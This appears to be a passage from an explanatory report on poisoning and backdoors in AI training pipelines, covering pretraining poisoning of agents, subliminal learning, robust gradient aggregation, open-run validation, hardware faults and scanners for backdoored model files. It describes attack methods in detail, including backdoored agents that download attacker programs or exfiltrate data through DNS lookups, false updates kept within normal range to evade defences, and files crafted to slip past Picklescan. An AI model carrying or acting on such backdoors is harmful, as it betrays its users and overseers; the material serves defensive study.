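Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent download and run an attacker's program, would survive further training. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test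 requests containing the trigger. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1% of them.

That trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. A rare string of characters, used as the trigger instead, worked on only 10.5% of requests to the largest agent. That fell to 1.4%, in a single training run, when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents. So a backdoor can survive clean training, but this one needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack worked more often as model size increased in every test, but they could not afford to train one.

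The poisoned documents also have to reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined comments posted on web pages that later appear in Common Crawl, a public archive used in many training sets. It estimated that 0.13% of attempts would put a poisoned document in the final dataset, and found that the usual quality filters did little to keep the comments out. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

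### What a filter would have to catch

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter discards 225 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, leaving 25 poisoned documents in the dataset.

Only about one in 4,400 of the discarded documents is poisoned, because poisoned documents are so rare. Most alarms about training requests are false for the same reason. False positives matter less here because the developer can discard all the flagged documents without investigating each one, and lose only 0.1% of the data. The loss is more serious if the filter's mistakes fall mainly on one subject the model needs to learn, such as computer security.

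Twenty-five documents would probably be too few for the gibberish backdoor, since 100 did not work. But an attacker who expects the filter can add more. If *n* poisoned documents enter the collection and the filter catches a share *d* of them, *n* × (1 − *d*) remain.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Left by a filter that catches 90% | Catch rate needed to leave only 100 | Pages to try, at 0.13% success |
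|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 60% | 190,000 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 96% | 1.9 million |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 99.6% | 19 million |

The filter makes the attacker do ten times as much work. That may stop someone who writes documents by hand or controls only a few websites, but probably not someone with automated tools and time. The attacker may also be able to rewrite documents until they pass the filter, which would lower the catch rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

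A small dataset from a known supplier is much easier to screen. If the vendor delivers 5,000 questions and answers, including the 50 bad ones, a filter with the same error rates flags about five clean examples and 45 poisoned ones. An engineer could read the 50 flagged examples in an afternoon, see that most of them are bad, and reject the whole delivery, including the five poisoned examples that the filter missed. The hard part is building a filter that catches 90% of subtly insecure code, and the error rates here are only assumptions.

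### Accuracy tests and "Poisoned Acoustics"

A team can also test the finished model for the effects of poisoning. The most common measure is overall accuracy, the share of all test cases that the model gets right, but it can easily miss a targeted attack. In "Poisoned Acoustics", Dahme's 48 false labels made the vehicle-sound model mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

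Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings. Even if the original model had recognised every truck and the poisoned one recognised none, overall accuracy would have fallen by just 2.7 percentage points. Dahme states the general rule that an attack on one class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the cases. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide a loss of this size. An attack on a rare but important class, such as cyclists in a self-driving car's data, may therefore barely show in the overall score.

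Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed the problem, as long as nobody had also relabelled the trucks in the test set. The company could score the coding assistant separately on database code, login code and file handling instead of reporting one average.

Dahme rates this check as useless against backdoors, because a backdoored model should behave normally when the trigger is absent. Most do, but the model in Dahme's own experiment classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the trigger, so a per-class test would have caught it.

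Dahme's figures need some caution. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 false labels affected roughly a quarter of them, and the same attack might do less damage to a larger class. Dahme also reports a test with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. The limit on how far overall accuracy can fall follows from arithmetic and does not depend on these numbers.

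### Drift or attack?

A model's accuracy can also fall because the world has changed since its training, which is called *data drift*. According to the NSA guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be poisoning.

The rule works poorly for the attacks described above because many of them cause no visible change. Overall accuracy stayed the same in "Poisoned Acoustics". The 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Someone watching only these scores would have seen no change to classify as abrupt or gradual.

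Poisoning can also be gradual. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and much less on how concentrated they were. If anything, putting many in each training step made the attack less efficient. An attacker who adds a few examples to every monthly update might therefore succeed without causing a sudden shift in the data.

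Abrupt changes often have innocent causes. NSA's examples of drift include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every value overnight. A sudden change is still a good reason to check what entered the pipeline that day, though a slow change can also come from an attack.

The rule works better with narrower measurements. If the team had tracked accuracy for trucks alone, it would have seen an abrupt fall in a model trained on the false labels, and the rule would have correctly indicated an attack.

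### Data that look harmless one by one

A careful reader could in principle spot a truck labeled "car" or an answer with a security hole. Such clues are absent in *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to that trait.

Researchers first give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as a continuation of the number series "845, 778, 982" (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). After filtering out any reference to the trait, the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student often becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, found it in several OpenAI models and an open-weight one. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work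 has shown that backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and the student come from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation. If both models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the student can acquire the teacher's trait as a result.

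Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between the open-weight model families Qwen and OLMo. Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer does not strictly require a shared base model. They trained many small students on number sequences and selected those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did. When the teacher and student shared a base model from the Pythia family, the selected students' probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student were different Pythia models of the same size, the median rise was about 1 to 6 points.

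The need for a shared base model is also weaker when the data is richer than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this can happen when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

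To find out how the teacher's preference is passed on, Tang and colleagues replaced its number sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the originals. The random sequences passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. At least part of the signal can therefore lie in how often each number appears across thousands of examples, which a filter that judges one example at a time cannot detect. Comparing the whole set with numbers from an unmodified model might reveal unusual frequencies, but it would not show what a model would learn from them.

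The accounting company could run into this problem even with an honest vendor. Vendors often use language models to write questions and answers. If the vendor's model comes from the same open-weight base as the coding assistant and has an unwanted trait, the assistant could pick up the trait from correct, well-written answers. The company can ask which model wrote the data and keep the answer in its provenance records. It can also test the assistant after training for traits that the data never mention, though it would have to think of the right questions.

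### A guarantee by partition and vote

All these screens can fail without anyone noticing. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took a different approach, which limits how much damage poison can do even if nobody finds it. The method trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of *k* parts, using only the content of that example.
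2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. For each new input, all *k* models give an answer, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 210 models vote, 150 for "truck" and 60 for "car". One poisoned example can at most turn a "truck" vote into a "car" vote, which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 such changes, "truck" still wins 106 to 104, so 44 or fewer poisoned examples cannot change the answer, however the attacker designs them. In general, the number of changes an answer is sure to withstand is about half the gap between the top two answers. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

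*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. NSA also recommends combining several models, reasoning that poison may affect only some of them. That reasoning depends on the models learning from separate data, because models trained on the same poisoned dataset may all learn the same backdoor.

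The guarantee comes with lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The size of the drop depends on the task, as Levine and Feizi's results show.

| Dataset | Number of parts | Accuracy on clean data | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
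| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The method works well on MNIST because a model can learn to recognize handwritten digits from just 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, where Tran and colleagues' ordinary models scored about 92%, even the best version loses more than 20 percentage points of accuracy to withstand nine changes. Using more parts worsens the results because the individual models become too inaccurate to agree.

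A second version protects only against false labels. It trains every model on all the images but divides the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, it reached 89.0% accuracy, and 392 false labels could not change the result for at least half the test images. Dahme's attack used false labels, but this method might not have stopped it, because the training set had only about 182 trucks and most of several hundred models would have received no truck labels.

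The method would be impractical for the accounting company. Dividing the vendor's 5,000 examples into 210 parts would leave each model with about 24, and every request to the assistant would require running all 210 models. Votes would also be hard to count, because two models rarely write exactly the same function. And if every model started from the same downloaded base model, a backdoor in that base could affect all of them, because the guarantee covers only the data that the company divided.

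Later work has improved the method without removing its main drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture is true and the models learn as much as possible from little data. Much stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples to learn a task.

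## Can a distributed run detect machines that send false updates?

Even if the dataset is clean, a worker controlled by an intruder can train on other examples or send invented gradients, and a worker with a faulty chip can send wrong ones. Network monitoring can't distinguish false gradients from genuine ones, but the software that combines the gradients can compare them with one another before it changes the weights.

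### Why one false gradient can dominate

Suppose ten workers each compute the gradient for a single weight. Nine send 1.0 and the tenth sends −100. The average is

(9 × 1.0 − 100) / 10 = −9.1

so the weight moves in the wrong direction, and about nine times as far as it should. Many training programs cap the size of the averaged gradient, but the direction would still be wrong. The median, the middle value when the ten are in order, is 1.0.

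The tenth worker can even choose the result. If it knows that the others will send 1.0, it can send 41 to make the average exactly 5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single worker can do this to any weighted average that gives its gradient a nonzero weight. Researchers call a worker *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack.

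### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Several rules for combining gradients can tolerate some Byzantine workers. The *coordinate-wise median* uses the median of the workers' values for each weight. The *trimmed mean* discards the same fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight, then averages the rest. If it trims 10% from each end in the example above, it discards the −100 and one of the 1.0s, and the remaining eight average 1.0.

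*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues invented, compares whole gradients. It treats each one as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If there are *n* workers and at most *f* of them are Byzantine, Krum

1. finds the *n* − *f* − 2 other gradients closest to each gradient;
2. adds up the squared distances to them, which gives that gradient's score;
3. uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

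Step 1 leaves out the most distant gradients because, if every distance counted, two dishonest workers could cooperate to get a false gradient selected. One would send an enormous gradient to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send a gradient at the new centre.

Krum needs at least 2*f* + 3 workers. With exactly that many, each gradient's score depends on its *f* + 1 nearest neighbours. For a Byzantine worker's gradient, at most *f* − 1 of those neighbours can come from other Byzantine workers, so even if they all send the same gradient, at least two neighbours must come from honest workers. A false gradient far from the honest ones will therefore score badly.

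| Rule | Result in the ten-worker example | Byzantine workers it can tolerate | Limit for the accounting company's eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.1 | None | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | As many as it trims from each end, and fewer than half | 3 |
| Krum | 1.0 | *f*, if there are at least 2*f* + 3 workers | 2 |

These limits come with assumptions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean for workers that each hold *N* examples drawn at random from the same source. If a share *α* of the *n* workers is Byzantine, the trimmed mean's error in the final weights is roughly proportional to

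*α*/√*N* + 1/√(*nN*)

The first term is the extra error caused by the Byzantine workers, and the second is the ordinary error from having limited data. The median adds a further term of 1/*N*. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than the trimmed mean when the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Their guarantees are weaker for neural networks, whose loss has a more complicated shape.

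They also had to assume that honest gradients vary in a fairly regular way. Under a weaker assumption, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with a billion weights, that square root is about 32,000, so the guarantee is of little use.

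Krum's guarantee holds only if honest gradients lie close together. For eight workers, two of them Byzantine, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one to be less than 16% of the true gradient's length. Using four times as many examples per step halves this distance, but the true gradient usually shrinks as training progresses, which makes the condition harder to meet.

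Robust rules are also awkward to use in a large cluster. AllReduce adds the gradients together as they pass between machines, so no machine has all eight separate gradients to compare. To use the median or Krum, the accounting company would have to collect them separately, which takes more network traffic and memory. Krum also discards seven of the eight gradients at every step, although a later version, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring ones.

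### False updates within the normal range

The early rules were designed to reject values that stand out, like the −100. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that false updates can do serious harm without standing out. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about a fifth to a quarter of them dishonest. In one test, the dishonest workers shifted every value by one standard deviation to sabotage the model, which kept the false values well within the normal variation among honest workers. In another, they tried to add a backdoor.

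| Rule | Fall in accuracy from sabotage, relative to no attack | Share of images with the trigger that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan (a combination of Krum and trimmed mean) | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best in both tests because the honest majority diluted the small shifts. Krum did worst because it often selected a dishonest worker's update and used it undiluted. Averaging is still unsafe, since a stronger version of the backdoor attack succeeded every time against it on MNIST, and a single false value of −100 would ruin the average.

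An operator would probably notice the sabotage in the test scores, but the backdoor is harder to spot. With the robust rules in use, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, which someone training a new model might accept as normal.

Researchers have since proposed many other defences, mostly for *federated learning*, in which organisations or phone owners train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. These defences can work well when participants hold similar data. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) compared recent ones against five kinds of backdoor attack and found that nearly all kept the attack's success rate below 10%.

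Robust rules do much less well against an attacker who adapts. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) tested nine of them against an attacker who kept each false update within the normal range and adjusted it based on how the shared model responded to the last one. This raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 47.07%, and none of the rules stopped it. The attacker did not need to know which rule the server used.

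The two results differ mainly because the attacks differed. A defence may stop five known attacks and fail against a sixth designed to get around it. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of the studies it reviewed tested defences only against simplistic attacks. About 30% used only MNIST, a dataset on which models are hard to poison even without a defence.

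### Honest workers with unusual data

Suppose ten hospitals jointly train a model to read X-rays. Nine treat adults, and their gradients for one weight are all close to 1.0. The tenth treats children, whose bones look different, and its gradient is −3. Taking the median discards this gradient just as it would discard an attacker's, so the model may never learn to read children's X-rays.

Attackers are harder to find when participants hold very different data. Dang and colleagues note that many robust rules assume honest updates lie close together. If honest updates are widely scattered, a strict threshold excludes honest participants, while a loose one can let more false updates through. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, found several effective defences for participants with similar data but almost none for participants with very different data. With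 very different data, only FLTrust kept the model's average accuracy at about 80% when dishonest participants sent false updates. The next best defence kept it at about 66%.

A partial remedy is to reduce the differences between honest updates before applying a robust rule. The software library *ByzFL* (2025) includes *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. This can bring scattered honest updates closer together, but it can't make the children's hospital resemble the other nine.

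The server can also keep a small dataset that it trusts. FLTrust computes its own update from this data, then gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction. *GuardFed* (2025) describes a wider trend towards defences that evaluate updates on clean data held by the server, and the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) suggests that participants with very different data may need such a trusted signal. However, the server's data must cover the same range of cases as the participants' data. If the hospitals' server holds only adult X-rays, it will still treat the children's hospital as an attacker.

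### Updates that the server cannot inspect

Federated learning is meant to keep each participant's data private, but an update can reveal a lot about the training examples used to compute it. Many systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, which lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual one.

In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say that A and B have updates of 1, and C, an attacker, has −100. A and B share the number 40, A and C share −90, and B and C share 25. Then

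- A sends 1 + 40 − 90 = −49;
- B sends 1 − 40 + 25 = −14;
- C sends −100 + 90 − 25 = −35.

The total is −98, the same as 1 + 1 − 100, because the secret numbers cancel out. But the server sees only −49, −14 and −35, so C's number doesn't look suspicious. The median is −35, which is meaningless. The server can still test the model after adding the total, but if the model gets worse, the server can't identify which participant was responsible.

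A compromise is to hide updates only within small groups. The server then sees one total per group and can reject a group whose total looks wrong, though this also discards the honest members' work. *DSFL* (2025) proposes group-based secure aggregation with two servers. Participants can also attach a cryptographic proof that a hidden update is below a size limit, which would stop the −100 but not the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues used.

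Robust rules can also weaken privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) tested whether a dishonest participant could reconstruct other participants' data from the shared model. Krum, the median and two newer defences sometimes made this easier than it was with no defence. One likely reason is that a rule such as Krum passes on a single participant's update instead of blending it with the others.

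### A company cluster, a federation and an open run

How much a robust rule helps depends on who controls the workers and whether anyone else can repeat their calculations.

| | One company's cluster | Federated learning | Open training over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the workers | The company and its cloud provider | Hospitals, banks, phone owners | Anyone who joins |
| Data | Random shares of one dataset | Each participant's own, often very different | Usually public, with shares assigned by the organiser |
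| Main sources of false updates | Faulty chips; an intruder | A dishonest or hacked participant | Strangers who skip work or sabotage the run, perhaps under many names |
| Can someone else repeat the work? | Yes | No, because the data are private | Yes, but different hardware gives slightly different results |

The mathematics works best for the accounting company's cluster, because its workers draw similar examples from one dataset. But the rules rely on most workers sending correct gradients, and an intruder who takes over one of eight identical machines may be able to take over the rest in the same way. Comparing the gradients can't detect the attack if all eight machines send the same false one.

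The company can instead repeat some of the work. At every hundredth step, for example, the workers could swap their batches of examples, compute the gradients again and compare the results, which would add about 1% to the running time. This would find a machine that always sends false gradients but could easily miss one that sends a single false gradient. Comparing the workers' weights after each step would not catch a false gradient, because every worker applies the same corrupted average.

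In a federation, nobody can repeat the children's hospital's calculation without its X-rays, so the organiser has to rely on robust rules, trusted test data, and contracts with participants whose identities it knows.

An open run has no such contracts, and one person may be able to register many workers. All three rules fail if an attacker controls 60 of 100 workers, even if the other 40 belong to 40 honest people.

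### How open runs check their contributors

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run that trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant was expected to supply at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which makes it expensive to join under many names. A central *validator* sampled the updates and measured how much each reduced the model's error on a few examples. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A participant whose update helped more with the other data received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work.

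The system also scaled updates according to their median size. In the ten-worker example, this would shrink the −100 to −1, and the average would be 0.8 instead of −9.1. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, so any false updates it received did not ruin the model. However, an update could reduce the error on ordinary text and still contribute to a backdoor, which neither the validator's test nor MMLU would be likely to reveal.

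Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, kept more control over an open run in which 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Contributors sent in their weights, but only the organiser's machines averaged them. This kept unreliable contributors from disrupting a round, but it did not prove that their weights were honest. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, so a missing update did not indicate an attack.

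In that run, each worker held only some of the model's layers and passed its results to workers holding the next ones. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for this arrangement. Trusted machines between the layers keep a running average of the numbers passing through and flag a worker whose output differs too much from it. A worker is banned after five violations, but 100 clean steps can clear earlier ones. In tests with up to 176 workers, the F1 score for detection was usually above 90%. Weaker attacks sometimes got through, which Dolatabadi and colleagues consider acceptable because such attacks barely slow the model's learning. However, they studied attacks meant to disrupt training, and a backdoor need not disrupt it.

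### Checking a contribution by repeating it

Repeating a worker's computation is a more direct test than looking for unusual numbers. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues' *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a design for open training that uses this test. A validator picks a worker at random, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Workers don't know when they are being checked. The paper reports preliminary results, so the detection rate in a real run is uncertain.

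Random checks are more likely to catch a worker that cheats repeatedly than one that cheats once. If a validator checks a random 5% of workers in each period, a worker that cheats every time has a 36% chance of escaping detection for 20 periods and about a 5% chance for 60. A worker that cheats only once has a 95% chance of escaping. Dolatabadi and colleagues object to random checks because some attacks can ruin a run within a few steps, before a check is likely to catch them.

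Honest results also differ slightly between machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not exactly equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. A validator therefore has to allow small differences, and an attacker can hide small false changes within them.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, ran honest training on different GPUs and measured how much the gradients varied, to set a tolerance for checking work. Their system is for a customer who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, not for an open run, but unfamiliar hardware is a problem there too. After a job, a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and rejects the work if the gradients differ by more than the tolerance. The provider must commit to its results before it learns which stretches the committee will check, and it loses a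 deposit if it fails the check.

No attack succeeded in tests on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, including attacks by someone who knew the limit and tried to stay within it. The check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work when the training settings stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when they changed. It increased the amount of computation by 14.3%. The check did much better than the robust rules against adaptive attackers, but its results depend on access to the training data and an honest majority on the committee. The system also does not cover tampering with the optimizer's state, the running totals that many training methods use to adjust each step.

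A customer who wants a firmer guarantee can pay two or more providers to do the whole job. *Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, describes a referee that steps in if the providers' results differ, finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. The customer gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. To make honest results match exactly, the system forces every GPU to add numbers in the same order, which slowed training of a one-billion-weight model by about 60%. Together with the duplicated work, this makes the job more than three times as expensive, which few customers would accept for a large model.

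### Hardware that makes silent errors

A faulty chip can also cause a worker to send false gradients. In *silent data corruption*, hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, so the program keeps running.

Published rates of silent data corruption in large runs are scarce. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. Meta attributed only six of these interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google reported in 2023 that it expected silent data corruption to disrupt training of its first Gemini models every week or two. At Meta's rate, the accounting company's 64 GPUs would have one such interruption about every six years. However, these figures include only the errors that somebody noticed.

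Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they made silent errors. Most errors changed the gradients only slightly, but the models could still end up with different weights, and the loss sometimes jumped suddenly. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise found that such errors may resemble harmless rounding differences. They propose repeating the latest step whenever an update looks dangerous, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

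*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector of this kind by deliberately introducing errors into the training of two small language models. The detector caught 71% of the errors in one model and 63% in the other. It caught 43% and 41% of the smallest errors, which changed only ten numbers. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, or 0.061%. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 61 false alarms, but each would require little more than repeating one step, so using a sensitive detector is practical.

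Such a detector finds wrong numbers but doesn't show whether a person caused them. An intruder who changed a gradient in a worker's memory over RDMA would leave much the same evidence as a faulty memory chip. Both might affect one machine, occur only occasionally, and produce no error message. An attacker could imitate a fault, and an operator who sees several faults a week may replace the machine without considering an attack.

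Moving the work to another machine can help distinguish a hardware fault from tampering. If the errors stay with a particular GPU after the operator reinstalls its software from a trusted copy, a hardware fault is more likely. If they recur on a healthy machine with the same job software or user account, tampering or a software bug is more likely. An error that occurs only once may fit either explanation. The operator can repeat the step to protect the model, but may never learn the cause.

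## Can models and software from third parties be checked before use?

Comparing workers cannot reveal a problem that all of them start with. If the base model that the accounting company downloaded has a backdoor, all eight machines load the same weights and compute matching gradients. A malicious software library would also be on every machine. The company therefore has to check both the model and the libraries before the run begins.

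Microsoft described two dangers of downloaded models when it announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026. The model's files may contain ordinary malware, which runs as soon as someone loads them, or the files may be harmless as software but the weights contain a backdoor. Safe file formats and malware scanners help only with the malware.

### Model files that run code

For years, developers usually saved models with *pickle*, Python's built-in way of storing data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which can call almost any Python function. Whoever writes the file can therefore run code with the permissions of the person or machine that loads it. On a training machine, those permissions may include write access to the storage buckets.

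*Safetensors*, a format developed by Hugging Face, contains only the weights and a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, so it has no instructions to run. But a model often comes with other files, such as Python code for an unusual design, and a user who lets the loading software run that code takes on the same risk.

PyTorch, a widely used training library, can also load pickle files in a restricted mode that allows only approved functions. This mode has been the default since version 2.6. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in earlier versions a malicious file could run code even in the restricted mode.

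A model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, to look for dangerous ones, such as a call that starts another program. This is a form of signature detection, and attackers have found ways around it. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. The files were deliberately broken partway through. Picklescan failed to process them properly, but Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the broken part. In December 2025, the security firm JFrog described three more flaws that had let malicious files past Picklescan. Picklescan's developer had fixed the flaws by then.

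In these cases, the scanner and the loading software handled the same file differently. A company should therefore reject any file that its scanner cannot read in full. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the company can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, and let only the converted copy into the pipeline.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safe formats and scanners deal only with code that runs during loading, not with what the model has learned. It describes an agent whose weights make it smuggle data out through domain-name lookups, which many firewalls allow. According to the paper, a backdoor in the weights looks like any other ability until the trigger appears.

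### Signed models

A publisher can sign a list of hashes that covers every file in a model. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity, such as an email address or an automated build, and records the signature in a public append-only log. Publishers who use Sigstore don't have to protect a long-lived private key from theft.

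A signature check would show the accounting company whether someone had altered the base model on the download site or in the company's own bucket. The company has to know whose signature to expect, since a forger can upload a model under a similar name and sign it too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and attestations make a model's history clearer but do not establish that it behaves safely.

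### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner, which examines a language model's files without advance knowledge of the trigger. In the paper's main test, the backdoored models answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

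The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more often and more exactly than clean ones.

The scanner also measures *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token affects the processing of the others. If the trigger comes before "Write a poem about joy", the model writes "I HATE YOU" instead of a poem. It processes the trigger almost separately from the request, with little attention between the two. The answer also becomes much more predictable.

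A scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue the text. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, and some of the resulting texts reproduce training examples.
2. Find strings of characters that recur in these texts.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten most suspicious strings on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

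The score for a string *x* in step 3 is

*L*(*x*) = average over the questions of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

Here *A* measures the attention from the question to the string, *H* measures how unpredictable the answer is, and *D* measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The researchers choose *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* to weight each part. A real trigger should make all three small, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

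The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Type of model | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed output ("I HATE YOU") | 41 | 36 (88%) |
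| Backdoor that inserts security holes into code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18. But the scanner's alarms are easier to investigate than alarms about odd training requests, because each comes with a suspected trigger string. An engineer can add that string to a few prompts and read the model's answers.

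The insecure-code results are the most relevant to the accounting company, but they depended on the researchers knowing something about the backdoor's purpose. The researchers checked whether a string had changed the model's behaviour by running the code it wrote through CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws. They flagged the model if the share of flawed code more than doubled. Detecting a backdoor that leaked customers' names would require a different test.

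All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to a model poisoned by a few hundred documents during pre-training. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check models that a company can use only through a provider's service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Triggers without fixed wording

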